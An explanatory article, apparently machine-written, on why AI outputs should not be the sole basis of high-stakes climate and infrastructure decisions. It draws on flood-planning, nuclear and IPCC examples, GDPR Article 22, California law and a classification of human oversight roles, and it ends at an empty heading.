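# The no-sole-delegation principle: AI outputs and human judgement in climate and infrastructure decisions

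## Climate and infrastructure decisions that use AI

A city can rarely afford to protect every neighbourhood that floods, so it must choose which defences to fund first. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now rank them. Under the no-sole-delegation principle, an AI output should not be the only basis for a high-stakes decision about climate risk or infrastructure. The city may use the ranking, and may well fund the schemes at the top of it, but someone has to be in a position to conclude otherwise. The principle's name is descriptive and does not come from a statute or planning standard.

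The question matters more as the use of AI spreads. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as increasingly essential to the American power grid, transport and communications, and argue that it is being adopted faster than safeguards against its risks are being developed.

In October 2026, Norwalk, a coastal city in Connecticut, considered a consultants' ranking of areas for flood protection. According to Norwalk Current's *Norwalk Flood plan points to five areas for early action*, the consultants scored each area on flood risk, vulnerable residents, roads and key buildings, scope for nature-based fixes, and whether the city could realistically build and pay for a project. They identified five areas for early action, four of them on the coast. One council member said that the worst flooding he heard about was inland,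 where drains fail and many residents have no flood insurance, and asked whether the consultants had used calls to the city's reporting system. They had not used them, at least not as a separate layer of the analysis. Another member asked why Water Street and the Broad River area did not rank higher. An official replied that Broad River already had funding and an earlier state-backed programme had studied Water Street, so the consultants had instructions not to repeat the work. The plan's funding source also favoured nature-based projects that help the habitat of Long Island Sound.

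Water Street's position on the list reflected the terms of the consultants' contract, not a mistake in the scoring, but anyone who had only the list would have read it as a sign of low risk. A machine-learning model used in place of the consultants could produce a list with the same gaps, and there might be nobody present who could explain them.

### Outputs, decisions and delegation

An AI output is anything the system produces, such as a prediction, score, ranking, recommendation, passage of text or control signal. California law similarly defines an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition appears in *SB 1011* (2026), an analysis by the state's Office of Senate Floor Analyses of a bill on AI in gas and electric utilities.

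A decision is a commitment to act or not to act, made by someone with the authority to make it, such as a commitment to pay for a wall, close a road or order people out of their homes. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) separates decisions from AI outputs in its methane alert system, which uses AI to find large leaks in satellite data. The model flags possible leaks, and at least two analysts independently review each flag. The decision is whether to notify the government or company concerned. UNEP's reason, as The Gleaner reported in *‘Human in the loop’* (2026), is that the model's outputs are "statistical inferences, not conclusive judgment".

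An AI output is advice when someone weighs it alongside other considerations and could decide against it. Delegation means leaving the decision to the system, either openly or in effect. A council delegates openly if it adopts a rule to fund whatever the software ranks first. It may have delegated in effect if it votes on every list but has neither the data nor the time to question one. Agreeing with the software does not by itself show delegation, because the list may be good. The test is whether any other evidence or judgement could have changed the result.

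### Planning, warning and control

Uses of AI in climate and infrastructure work differ mainly in how much time people have between an output and its consequences. They have months or years in planning, hours or days in forecasting, and often no time at all in equipment control.

A planning tool is software that helps people compare, rank or choose projects and policies before anyone builds or orders anything. In November 2025 the Global Covenant of Mayors announced a trial version of one such tool, a dashboard that gathers data on emissions and climate risks for all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities and offers AI-assisted recommendations on what each should do first (*GCoM and C40 Cities Launch "City Climate Compass"*, 2025). The first fifty municipalities to benefit checked preliminary results during its development. C40 Cities (2026), the city network that helped to create the tool, reported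 in May 2026 that Rio Branco had used it to structure its municipal climate plan and that Caxias do Sul, which had recently experienced extreme flooding, was using it across departments. Both accounts come from the tool's sponsors, and neither mentions a city rejecting a recommendation, so they are evidence that cities have adopted the tool but not of how much weight they give its recommendations.

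A newer English model bears even more directly on the choice of flood defences. Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, and the data company Snowflake combined building records, official flood maps, deprivation statistics and an AI analysis of more than 3,000 pages of flood-risk plans. Computer Weekly reported in *Ordnance Survey works with Snowflake to tackle flood risk* that the model identified 1.2 million homes at risk of falling outside flood protection measures. An Ordnance Survey consultant said that it shows "where to prioritise investment in critical flood defences". The model also estimated that up to 68% of the buildings it identified could be highly vulnerable, meaning they combine elevated flood risk with a deprived location. This definition of vulnerability is defensible, but it is a policy choice built into the output before any council sees a map.

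Forecasts and warnings leave less time for such questions. Dublin City Council began a winter pilot of an AI flood-warning system in November 2026. The engineering firm EMR Integrated Solutions built it using ten years of the council's flood-sensor data, together with river levels, rainfall, tides and national weather data. In trials, the system gave warnings 13 to 21 hours before floods, according to the Irish Times article *‘The most valuable thing we can give people is time’* (2026). Experienced staff will review every alert, and council staff will still make all decisions about flood protection and public warnings. Honolulu plans a similar arrangement for its own pilot, in which machine learning will flag threats in camera and gauge data and an emergency official will verify each conclusion, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Honolulu emergency managers want AI to help spot floods earlier*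 (2026).

A research team at the University of Galway is building a model to show, in the hours before a storm, which streets and properties are most likely to flood. Thomas McDermott, who co-leads the team, told The Irish Times for *Irish cities would have flooded badly* (2026) that local officials may now have dozens of browser tabs open and rely on local knowledge to make sense of them, which works less well when staff leave. The new model should replace the tabs, but even with a very good forecast, officials will still have to decide where to send crews and which roads to close.

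California's utilities use AI both to warn of fires and to plan work on their equipment. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses describes AI software that scans camera images for new fires, and other tools that identify the power equipment most likely to start one. The office calls the early results successful, with fewer ignitions from utility equipment and earlier notice to emergency crews, but gives no figures. A camera alert needs a response within minutes, while engineers can spend weeks debating a work programme based on a list of risky equipment. The two uses therefore suit different kinds of review, although the same company may run both.

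Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. CENTAUR, a European system for controlling sewers, is an early example. The Conversation's *Floods will cost the UK billions* describes software that manages spare capacity in a city's sewers "independently of humans". It uses fuzzy logic, which lets a controller treat a water level as partly high instead of simply above or below a threshold. Pilot installations ran in Coimbra in 2017 and Toulouse in 2018, at a cost in the tens of thousands of euros. The system offers little where sewers have no spare capacity. It sends control signals straight to the equipment, without a person approving each adjustment. People decide beforehand what the software may do and within what limits.

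Those pilots are old, but utilities routinely use automatic control. In 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the state's definition of an AI model probably covers power-plant control systems and outage-management software that utilities have run for decades. The Chamber was opposing a bill and had reason to stress the point, but the point is fair, because a principle that forbade all automatic control would forbid much of the existing grid.

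### AI at a nuclear plant, away from the controls

Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant, shows how far the mere presence of AI at a dangerous site can be from delegation. Its operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, bought a document-search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), the tool helps staff to find and summarise material in millions of pages of regulatory documents, with the plant's own procedures and reports to follow. The company reckoned that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year on such searches. One of its vice-presidents likened the tool to a "copilot" and said explicitly that it was not a "decision-maker". It runs on processors at the plant, without a cloud connection. (The Senate analysis can give the impression that the Frontier supercomputer does the searching; ORNL's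 *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* explains that Atomic Canyon used that machine to train the models.)

Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, argued that the risk is low because workers can go back to searching the old way if the tool fails. This holds when the failure is visible, but a search that misses one of six relevant reports looks much like a complete one, so a worker has no sign that they should search the old way. The summaries can also be wrong, but they don't change the original documents, so a worker who opens the original will find the correct instruction.

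Tamara Kneese, of the research group Data & Society, accepted that AI could make document retrieval more efficient but doubted that its use at the plant would stop there. Later developments partly support her doubt. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026) made a related assistant available to commercial nuclear plants across North America and said it was developing a troubleshooting guide that will take users through technical questions. *IEEE Spectrum*, in a passage that Slashdot quoted in *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), stressed that these assistants report to humans and stay well away from plant operations. A troubleshooting guide would still be separate from operations in the sense that it controls no equipment, but its text would bear much more directly on decisions about equipment than a list of search results does.

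### When a decision is high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is one whose errors can cause grave, widespread or hard-to-reverse harm. Four tests help to pick such decisions out.

The first test is how severe an error would be. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a failed model at a bank, which may send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which may cut off power or water. The second is how many people the error would affect, because a minor harm to a whole region can outweigh a serious one to a single household. The third is whether anyone can undo the error once they notice it. Pendleton and colleagues expect fewer chances to intervene or change course as AI displaces human labour. The last test is whether the same error recurs across many sites. A tired inspector misjudges a few culverts at random, while a badly trained model misjudges every culvert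 of the same type. The Senate analysis warns of such "systemically reproduced" errors.

A decision need not meet all four tests. Either grave harm or irreversible harm is enough, and repetition matters because it can make a small error widespread. The tests also have no cut-off. California's bill would require human review of AI that is "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact", and the Senate's analysts concede that the regulator may have to judge uses case by case.

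A sea wall is a high-stakes decision by almost any definition. If it is too low or in the wrong place, people behind it can drown, and the concrete will stand for decades. The money spent on it can't be recovered either, and Norwalk's council president expected flood works to cost tens of millions of dollars, more than the city's capital budget could cover alone. Norwalk's plan also includes rain gardens and restored wetlands, which the city can start small and expand as conditions change, and where errors cost much less to correct. Repetition also raises the stakes when many cities take their priorities from one tool, even though each city builds a given wall only once. Every Brazilian municipality has free access to the Compass, so a bad assumption in it could shape plans in hundreds of places. Using a tool in another country raises the same worry. ICLEI Africa, part of a network of local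 governments, is working with New York University and officials in Cape Coast and Cape Town to adapt a machine-learning flood and heat tool to African cities rather than use it unchanged.

Scheduling a single maintenance inspection is usually a low-stakes decision, but adopting a rule that ranks thousands of them may be a high-stakes one. If a crew inspects a drain in May instead of April, usually nothing happens, and the next round corrects the order. Geolava, an AI company, scores the condition of roads and drains for Florida's transport department and tells planners where to look first. Its chief executive told Tom's Guide, in *Will your neighborhood flood during a hurricane?*, that the system forecasts flood risk on road assets with about 87% accuracy. That is a vendor's figure, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the assets flood. If one in twenty does, a model that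 predicted no flooding anywhere would be right 95% of the time. Planners also need to know which assets the model gets wrong. If it consistently underestimates the risk to one kind of culvert, crews will neglect all culverts of that kind, and the first severe storm could damage many of them at once.

A needless evacuation order puts many people on the road in bad weather and may make them slower to leave next time, but officials can lift it, whereas an order that comes too late can't be corrected. The most serious cases are also the rarest, so an AI model trained on ten or twenty years of data may have no comparable event to learn from. Its output is therefore least tested in the conditions most likely to require an evacuation. In January 2025, for example, Storm Éowyn pushed a surge of 2.6 metres into Galway's port, higher than any in the 20 years of tide records that the engineer Indiana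 Olbert examined. The city escaped serious flooding because the surge met a low, outgoing tide. Forecasters had expected gusts of up to 130 km/h, but four weather stations recorded more than 180 km/h.

### What the principle leaves open

The principle permits both AI advice and automation. A city may use software to rank its flood schemes, and a utility may let a controller open valves all night. People disagree about what humans must contribute and whether the law should require it.

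Promises of human oversight vary a good deal in what they require. Honolulu's emergency director said that there would "always, always be a human element", which leaves open what that human must know or be able to do. UNEP's rule of two independent reviewers is more specific. United Nations University's *Doubt and Cross-Validate Protocol* asks for more, including contextual knowledge, accountability and the authority to reject a recommendation when the stakes are high, but it applies these requirements to cases "where speed is not critical". A Dublin engineer with 13 hours to act can compare an alert with the river gauges and call a colleague, but a sewer controller operating in a cloudburst leaves nobody time for such checks.

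California's bill would have the utilities regulator write requirements for human review. Opponents doubt that the regulator has the expertise and fear that its rules would hold back useful tools. Dublin's council committed to reviewing every alert without such a law, and Atomic Canyon has voluntarily briefed the federal nuclear regulator on its plans.

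## When an AI output is the sole basis of a decision

To make the test for delegation more exact, write a decision as

D = f(A, E)

where D is the decision, A is the AI output and E is all the other evidence and judgement that bears on it, such as gauge readings, site visits, residents' complaints and an engineer's doubts. The function f stands for how the people responsible really decide, which may differ from the written procedure. Now hold A fixed and vary E. If no realistic change in E would change D, the AI output is the sole basis of the decision.

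A change is "realistic" if it could plausibly have turned up in the case at hand and reached the decision-makers in time. For example, a survey might have found the existing wall sound, or a river gauge might have contradicted the forecast. If the test counted every imaginable change, almost no decision would qualify as based solely on an AI output, since even a careless council would cancel a planned sea wall if it learned that the sea had retreated by a mile. Even an accurate gauge is no safeguard if its readings sit in another department's database and nobody looks at them, because a different reading would not have changed the decision.

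An AI output is the principal basis of a decision when it normally settles the matter but strong evidence against it would override it. It is a contributing basis when it is one consideration among several and an ordinary change in the others could alter the result. The two differ by degree, and the no-sole-delegation principle forbids neither.

Written weights are a poor guide to whether a city relies on an AI output alone. Suppose that software and engineers each score a flood scheme from 0 to 1, that the software's score carries 90% of the weight, and that the city funds any scheme with a combined score above 0.5. If the software scores a scheme at 0.8, that contributes 0.72 to the combined score, so the scheme qualifies for funding even if every engineer gives it a zero. The formula always includes the engineers' scores, but they can affect the result only when the software's score is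 between about 0.44 and 0.56. Outside that range, the software's score is the sole basis of the decision unless the council is willing to depart from its formula.

Evidence that agrees with an AI output can still be part of the basis for a decision. If a model and river gauges both indicate a flood, and officials would not have acted had the gauges shown no sign of one, then the decision rested partly on the gauges, even though they only confirmed the model's output.

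### What an approval rate shows

The test is what people would have done if the evidence had been different, which can't be determined from a record of what they did. If reviewers at a utility approve 98% of an AI system's recommendations, that rate is consistent with both rubber-stamping and a very good system.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. One reviewer checks them all and rejects exactly those 20, approving 98%. A second reviewer reads none of them and approves every recommendation that comes with a complete form. Twenty forms are incomplete, so she also approves 98%. If incomplete forms are unrelated to the errors, the second reviewer will on average approve more than 19 of the 20 wrong recommendations.

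A lower approval rate would not show that reviewers catch errors. A reviewer who rejected one recommendation in five at random would approve 80% of them, which looks properly sceptical, but would still pass about 16 of the 20 errors. Careful reviewers could also approve 100% of recommendations if the system made no mistakes that month. Careful and careless reviewers differ in how they respond to wrong outputs, which the overall approval rate does not measure.

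### "Solely" in European law

The best-known legal rule against sole reliance is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes the rule as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented.

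The EU is now revising Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the package would turn Article 22 from a right into a provision that sets out when automated decisions are allowed. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, appears to have removed that change from its first draft. The Council's later draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right. It also clarifies the exception for contracts, so that a company could automate a decision that a contract makes necessary even if a person could have made it instead.

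The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until the Parliament settles its own position, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing article applies until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

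Neither version makes clear how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that lawyers widely read the article as requiring a human in the loop, meaning someone whose contribution is necessary before the decision can take effect. They classify a mandatory sign-off as human-in-the-loop "however routine" it is. But they do not claim that a routine signature is adequate oversight, and they distinguish a person's position in the process from the information, capacity and authority needed to make a difference there.

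The sole-basis test is stricter than this reading of Article 22. If a person would have signed whatever the file contained, their signature adds nothing to E. If a law required only a signature, an organisation could comply by hiring someone to sign.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed another way around the rule in its SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. As Baum and Laux note, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The ruling concerns scores on which others rely heavily. Had the Court held otherwise, the agency could have argued that it only supplied a number, and the bank could have argued that an employee made the decision, leaving the applicant with no automated decision to challenge.

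Heavy reliance is not strictly sole reliance. A bank that nearly always follows a score might still depart from it for a customer with an unusual history, which would make the score the principal basis for its decisions but not the sole one. The ruling therefore applies "solely" to some decisions that the test above would exclude. It also puts a duty on whoever produces the score, who may know far more than the bank about how the score can go wrong. The same reasoning would put a duty on the vendor of a flood-ranking tool whose customers nearly always fund the top of the list, if Article 22 applied to flood rankings.

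### Why Article 22 stops short of dams and grids

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to most climate and infrastructure decisions. The right it grants belongs to a "data subject", the person whom the data describe, and the GDPR covers only information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A model that advises on releasing water from a dam uses reservoir levels and rainfall forecasts to produce a gate setting. Families downstream may lose their homes, a graver effect than losing a loan, but the system has processed no data about them and has made no decision about any of them individually. The same is true when a grid operator cuts power to a whole district to save the rest of the network.

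Some infrastructure decisions come closer. A utility might disconnect one household because of a software assessment of its meter data and payment history. A city might rank named owners for offers to buy their flooded houses. A lender that refused someone a mortgage because of the house's flood score would raise a question much like the one in SCHUFA. These systems sort people, or something closely tied to a person, whereas most planning tools sort places and equipment.

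Extending Article 22 to public works would require changes to its exceptions as well as a wider definition of data, because the exceptions suit private dealings. A loan applicant can consent to an automated decision about the loan, but nobody can consent to a decision about a sea wall on behalf of everyone who lives behind it, and residents who object can't be exempted because they share the same wall.

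### Sole and primary reliance in California

California's SB 947, a law on AI at work, goes further than Article 22 in one respect, by distinguishing two degrees of reliance. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its sponsor claimed it would be the first law of its kind in the United States (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

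GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which bars an employer from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use output that it can't corroborate or that the reviewer concludes is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must also receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on such a system and that a human reviewed the decision.

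The value of the corroboration depends on what the reviewer looks at. The law lets the reviewer use other material, such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews, but it also lets the reviewer rely on the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because scanner logs show long idle periods. A reviewer who rereads the logs can confirm that the periods were long, and would catch a mistake in the arithmetic, but would not learn that the conveyor had broken down, which a conversation with a colleague might reveal. An analysis by the California Assembly described an earlier version of the bill as requiring "independent corroboration", but the word "independent" does not appear in the text the governor signed.

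The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", so employers can argue that adding any reviewer, even one who would never disagree, turns sole reliance into primary reliance. A rule on the burden of proof partly offsets this. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer knows how it reached the decision and the dismissed worker usually doesn't.

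Enforcement is lighter, with a penalty of $500 per violation and enforcement left to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an earlier version would also have let workers sue for damages themselves, but the legislature removed that provision.

SB 947 counts cities, counties and special districts as employers. A California water district that relied mainly on software to dismiss a pump operator would therefore need a person to corroborate the decision. SB 947 would not apply if the same district let software choose which levee to raise.

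### An ozone standard from a chatbot

American administrative law covers public decisions that these two laws do not, because it concerns an agency's reasons, regardless of whose data the agency used. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence*. When he asked ChatGPT about the national limit for ozone in the air, it clearly and confidently recommended cutting the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. He asks whether the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could lawfully cite ChatGPT's answers as the sole basis for a new limit.

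His answer is no. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". A decision fails if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. To defend a limit of 60 parts per billion, the EPA would need a record showing that its officials had reviewed the evidence on ozone and health, compared alternative limits, including the existing one, and explained their choice. The Clean Air Act adds other requirements, such as consulting an advisory committee.

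Much of the argument depends on validation, which means showing that a tool does what the agency needs it to do. If a tool performs a narrow task many times, an agency can validate it by comparing its answers with real outcomes or human decisions. The EPA sets essentially one national standard per pollutant, so there is no series of past answers to check. A chatbot also predicts likely words from patterns in existing text, including a good deal about ozone, rather than comparing what would happen under different limits. The agency could therefore validate the chatbot's answer only by doing the same analysis it would have needed without the chatbot.

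Coglianese thinks that an agency may rely on an AI tool that has proved better than human judgement at its task, and that deliberately refusing to use such a tool would "almost certainly" be arbitrary too. This view conflicts only partly with a flat rule against sole reliance, because high-stakes decisions about climate and infrastructure are often one of a kind. Choosing where to build a sea wall is much more like setting the ozone standard than like a task that software repeats ten thousand times a year. The two positions do conflict over decisions that are both grave and frequent, such as cutting power to lines in high winds, where a utility might in time collect enough results to show that a model does better than its staff.

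The essay predicts how courts would apply an old test, and cites no ruling on a regulation that an agency took from a chatbot. A court also reviews the agency's record, which may not show why the agency decided as it did. Officials could adopt the chatbot's answer of 60 and then write a long analysis to support it, and the record would look much as it should. But if no finding in the analysis could have changed their choice, the chatbot's answer was still the sole basis of the decision.

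### A reviewer who only clicks "approve"

Suppose a utility requires a person to approve each AI-generated pump schedule before it takes effect, and she always clicks "approve". She is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because nothing happens without her. But the AI output is still the sole basis of the decision under the sole-basis test, because she would have approved the schedule even if the facts had been different.

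Her reasons do not change that result. She may lack access to the pump data, have only four seconds to review each schedule, or trust the software over her own observations, a tendency known as automation bias. Each cause would need a different remedy.

A fast click does not by itself show that the AI output was the sole basis of a decision. An engineer who has watched the river all night may approve a flood alert in two seconds, and would have refused it had the water been falling. Her judgement was in E before the alert arrived. A harder case is a reviewer who approves everything but would stop if a colleague called to say that someone was working inside the culvert. The output is the principal basis if such a call is a realistic possibility, but it is the sole basis if crews cannot reach the control room, even though the reviewer would have listened.

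### Options that disappear before anyone sees them

A planning tool might assess 40 possible flood schemes and show a committee the five it ranks highest. If the committee visits the sites, argues for a month and picks the scheme the tool ranked fourth, it has not simply rubber-stamped the tool's ranking.

The committee in effect made two decisions. It relied on plenty besides the tool when it chose among the five schemes, but only on the tool when it rejected the other 35, because it did not know about them. A resident's photographs of a flooded street could not have saved a scheme that no member had heard of. The output was therefore the sole basis for the decisions that mattered to most of the neighbourhoods. Norwalk's council members could ask why Water Street ranked low because they knew the street and could see that it was missing from the top of the list. Members who know a city less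 well, or who face a list of 4,000 culverts, have little chance of noticing that something is missing.

Not every filter amounts to sole reliance on AI. If a council decides to consider nothing above $50 million and software applies the limit, the exclusions follow from the council's own judgement, which it can revise. A learned score is different because the people who use it may be unable to tell why a scheme scored below the cutoff.

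It also matters whether a filter wrongly includes items or wrongly leaves them out, because omissions are harder to spot. In another of Coglianese's examples, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, asked a language model which veterans' health contracts were not "directly supporting patient care". They treated the contracts it selected as candidates for cancellation, apparently including some for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said that he would never recommend running it and acting on the results. Anyone who read that list could at least have spotted the safety equipment, whereas someone who reads only the areas a flood tool selects won't see a neighbourhood it wrongly dropped.

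### Two systems that agree

An agency worried about relying on one model might buy a second and act only when the two agree. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives a yes-or-no flood warning and is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time, so when they agree they are wrong in about one case in 82. If all their errors come from the same faulty data, they always agree and are wrong one time in ten, so the second model raises the agency's confidence without reducing its errors.

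Models in this field often share data because the supply of gauges, satellites and tide records is limited. Two models trained on Galway's tide records from before Storm Éowyn would both have lacked an example of a surge that high, and their agreement about the worst case would have reflected that gap.

Asking one model the same question twice is an even weaker check, because the model can repeat the same misreading. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* that engineers can adjust a language model's settings to make its answers more predictable, but that this does not make them faithful to the science.

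When a decision uses two independent AI models, each gives evidence about whether the other is right, so neither output alone is the sole basis. But if no person's judgement and no evidence from outside the two systems could change the result, the agency has still delegated the decision to AI. For the purposes of the principle, A should therefore include every AI output that feeds the decision, and E only what remains. Human reviewers can have a similar problem. UNEP's second methane analyst is valuable to the extent that the two analysts can notice different things, and less so if both see only the image and the outline that the model drew on it.

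### AI that reads for a human panel

The hardest case is a panel of capable people who deliberate properly over evidence that AI has chosen and summarised for them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, may soon face a version of this. Its last full assessment involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers, and ran to about 8,000 pages. Contributors to the next one must assess tens of thousands of papers, so software that can search and summarise them is obviously attractive.

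Buck and colleagues describe four ways this might develop before 2030, depending on how far AI automates the work and how far society accepts it. They present these as thought experiments, not predictions. The scenario closest to sole reliance is "rise of the agents", in which AI agents continuously screen new research, write syntheses and update draft chapters, keeping a detailed log for the authors to check. The author's role changes from writer to "expert verifier and agent manager".

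Under the test, the problem is that E has come to depend on A. The authors' evidence is the literature, but they know it through the software's selection and summaries. Even if they argue for weeks over what those summaries imply, a contrary paper that the agents never retrieved can't affect the conclusion. The log helps with papers that the agents misread, since an author can open the original, but it helps less with papers they missed, which an author would find only by searching elsewhere. Buck and colleagues note that confining the agents to databases of peer-reviewed work could make it hard to include Indigenous knowledge and reports from outside the journals. If so, the agents would systematically omit those sources.

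Baum and Laux note that two people in the same position in a process can differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the AI system or through it. A radiologist who examines a scan and the patient's history after AI has flagged an abnormality keeps an independent view. An author who has read only the AI's account of a body of research has much less basis for questioning it.

In the scenario that Buck and colleagues call the "superior truth machine", people still direct the search and make the final judgements, but the public trusts AI summaries more than human ones. Outside groups publish rival AI-written assessments, and assessment authors may have to justify each departure from the AI versions. The AI output is not the sole basis here, because the authors can reject it. But rejecting it takes more work than accepting it, so it could shift from a contributing basis towards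 the principal one. Government delegations, which approve the summaries for policymakers, might use their own AI agents in the negotiations. If the authors and delegations all consulted similar models, several layers of human approval could depend on a single AI interpretation of the literature.

The remaining two scenarios show the drawbacks of refusing to use AI tools. Under "anticipatory resistance", wary authors read mostly by hand and can't keep up with the volume of research, though they know tools could help. Under "public backlash", some authors or chapter teams avoid automated tools, and papers that used generative AI may be filtered out. People leave things out too, and a tired author who skips the last 300 papers also shapes the evidence, as a search algorithm would.

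Buck and colleagues argue that much of the IPCC's value comes from the discussions in which hundreds of researchers, and then governments, agree on an account of the climate. Governments would not have the same reason to accept a machine-written summary as their own, even if it were flawless.

Whether using AI-selected evidence amounts to sole reliance therefore depends partly on who is on the panel. IPCC authors are specialists, and many would notice if a draft omitted a well-known study in their field. Their knowledge is then part of E, so the software's selection is not the sole basis for what the draft includes. A city committee that asks the same software for the evidence on sea walls may have no member who has read any of the studies, and so no one who would notice a missing one.

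## Approving, stopping and setting limits: three human roles

An operator who must approve a pump schedule before it takes effect has a different kind of influence from one who can only stop a schedule already running. Baum and Laux base their classification of human roles on this difference. They complain that people use "human in the loop" for arrangements with little in common, such as an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. They propose sorting such cases by asking what would happen if the person did nothing.

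### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate, because no decision can take effect without that person. A person on the loop is more like a switch, because the process produces decisions anyway, but the person can prevent, change or override them.

The same person can be a gate for one step and a switch for another. In Baum and Laux's example, the driver of a self-driving car must confirm each lane change, but the car reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrules it. Similarly, in Dublin's flood-warning pilot, the software alerts council staff without needing approval, but the staff are a gate for public warnings, which go out only if they decide to issue them. This protects Dublin against false alarms more than against missed floods. If the software misses a flood, staff have no alert to review, and someone has to notice the rising river by other means.

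An operator may go months without using her stop switch. If she watches an automatic system all night and never intervenes, she makes no causal difference to what it does, and the log of her shift looks the same as if she had slept through it. Baum and Laux do not conclude that her vigilance was worthless, because she would have stopped a bad instruction if there had been one. When she does intervene, she becomes necessary to that outcome, as an approver is to every outcome, so people who see only the interventions can easily confuse the two roles.

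### Watching live, checking later and setting limits

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of supervisor on the loop. A synchronous supervisor can intervene before an output takes effect. An asynchronous supervisor reviews past operations, perhaps through daily logs or weekly audits, and changes how the system will behave in future. An anticipatory supervisor sets limits in advance on what the system may do.

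Supervision is synchronous if the supervisor can stop a decision before it takes effect, however long the wait, and asynchronous if she can only review it afterwards. Suppose a utility holds the night's valve settings until eight in the morning, and an engineer can strike out any of them before then. She is a synchronous supervisor. If the valves move at midnight and she reads the log at eight, she is an asynchronous one. If a setting has flooded a street by then, she can only make sure the software does not flood it again. Later review is therefore weak protection against irreversible harm. It is better at finding small errors that recur, which may be invisible in any single decision.

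Anticipatory control suits actions that happen too fast for a person to approve or stop. A car may brake in an emergency before the driver can react, but someone can adjust in advance how sensitive the brakes are or at what distance they engage. The equivalent for a sewer controller would be a maximum water level in each tank and a maximum flow through each valve.

Baum and Laux give three conditions that distinguish anticipatory control from ordinary design, which also constrains what a machine can do. People must set the limits during the system's working life, set them for the particular place where it operates, and be able to revise them after seeing how it behaves. A utility that accepts the vendor's default limits and never reviews them does not meet these conditions, even if the defaults are sensible.

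### Why oversight needs more than a position

Someone can hold either position without being able to do anything useful in it. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for a person whom an organisation has systematically prepared and who can monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough.

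They assign oversight to someone on the loop. A person who has to approve every decision is part of the process, which makes it difficult for them to supervise it. An alert supervisor with a working stop control may therefore protect the public better than an approver who clicks through a queue, even though the approver appears to have more power.

For a supervisor at a dam, capacity would include a reservoir level reading that does not come through the AI system, knowledge of what a release would do downstream, enough time to think, and authority to refuse. The stop control also has to work on everything the software has started. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* makes this point in its title. If the software has queued six gate movements and the supervisor's command cancels only the one on her screen, the other five will go ahead.

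A person's capacity to do the job can also decline while their position stays the same. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that her sense of which patients are in danger comes from its model. She can still override it, but she has fewer independent grounds for doing so. Something similar could happen to a flood officer who has spent ten winters with the same forecasting tool.

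At small utilities, the only person on shift may have to both approve the software's actions and oversee it. To reduce this conflict, Baum and Laux suggest having someone elsewhere in the organisation review patterns across many decisions, and having the software show the operator where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Finding out how often reviewers catch errors requires experiments, because a classification of roles cannot settle that question.

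### Where the automation scale crosses from approval to veto

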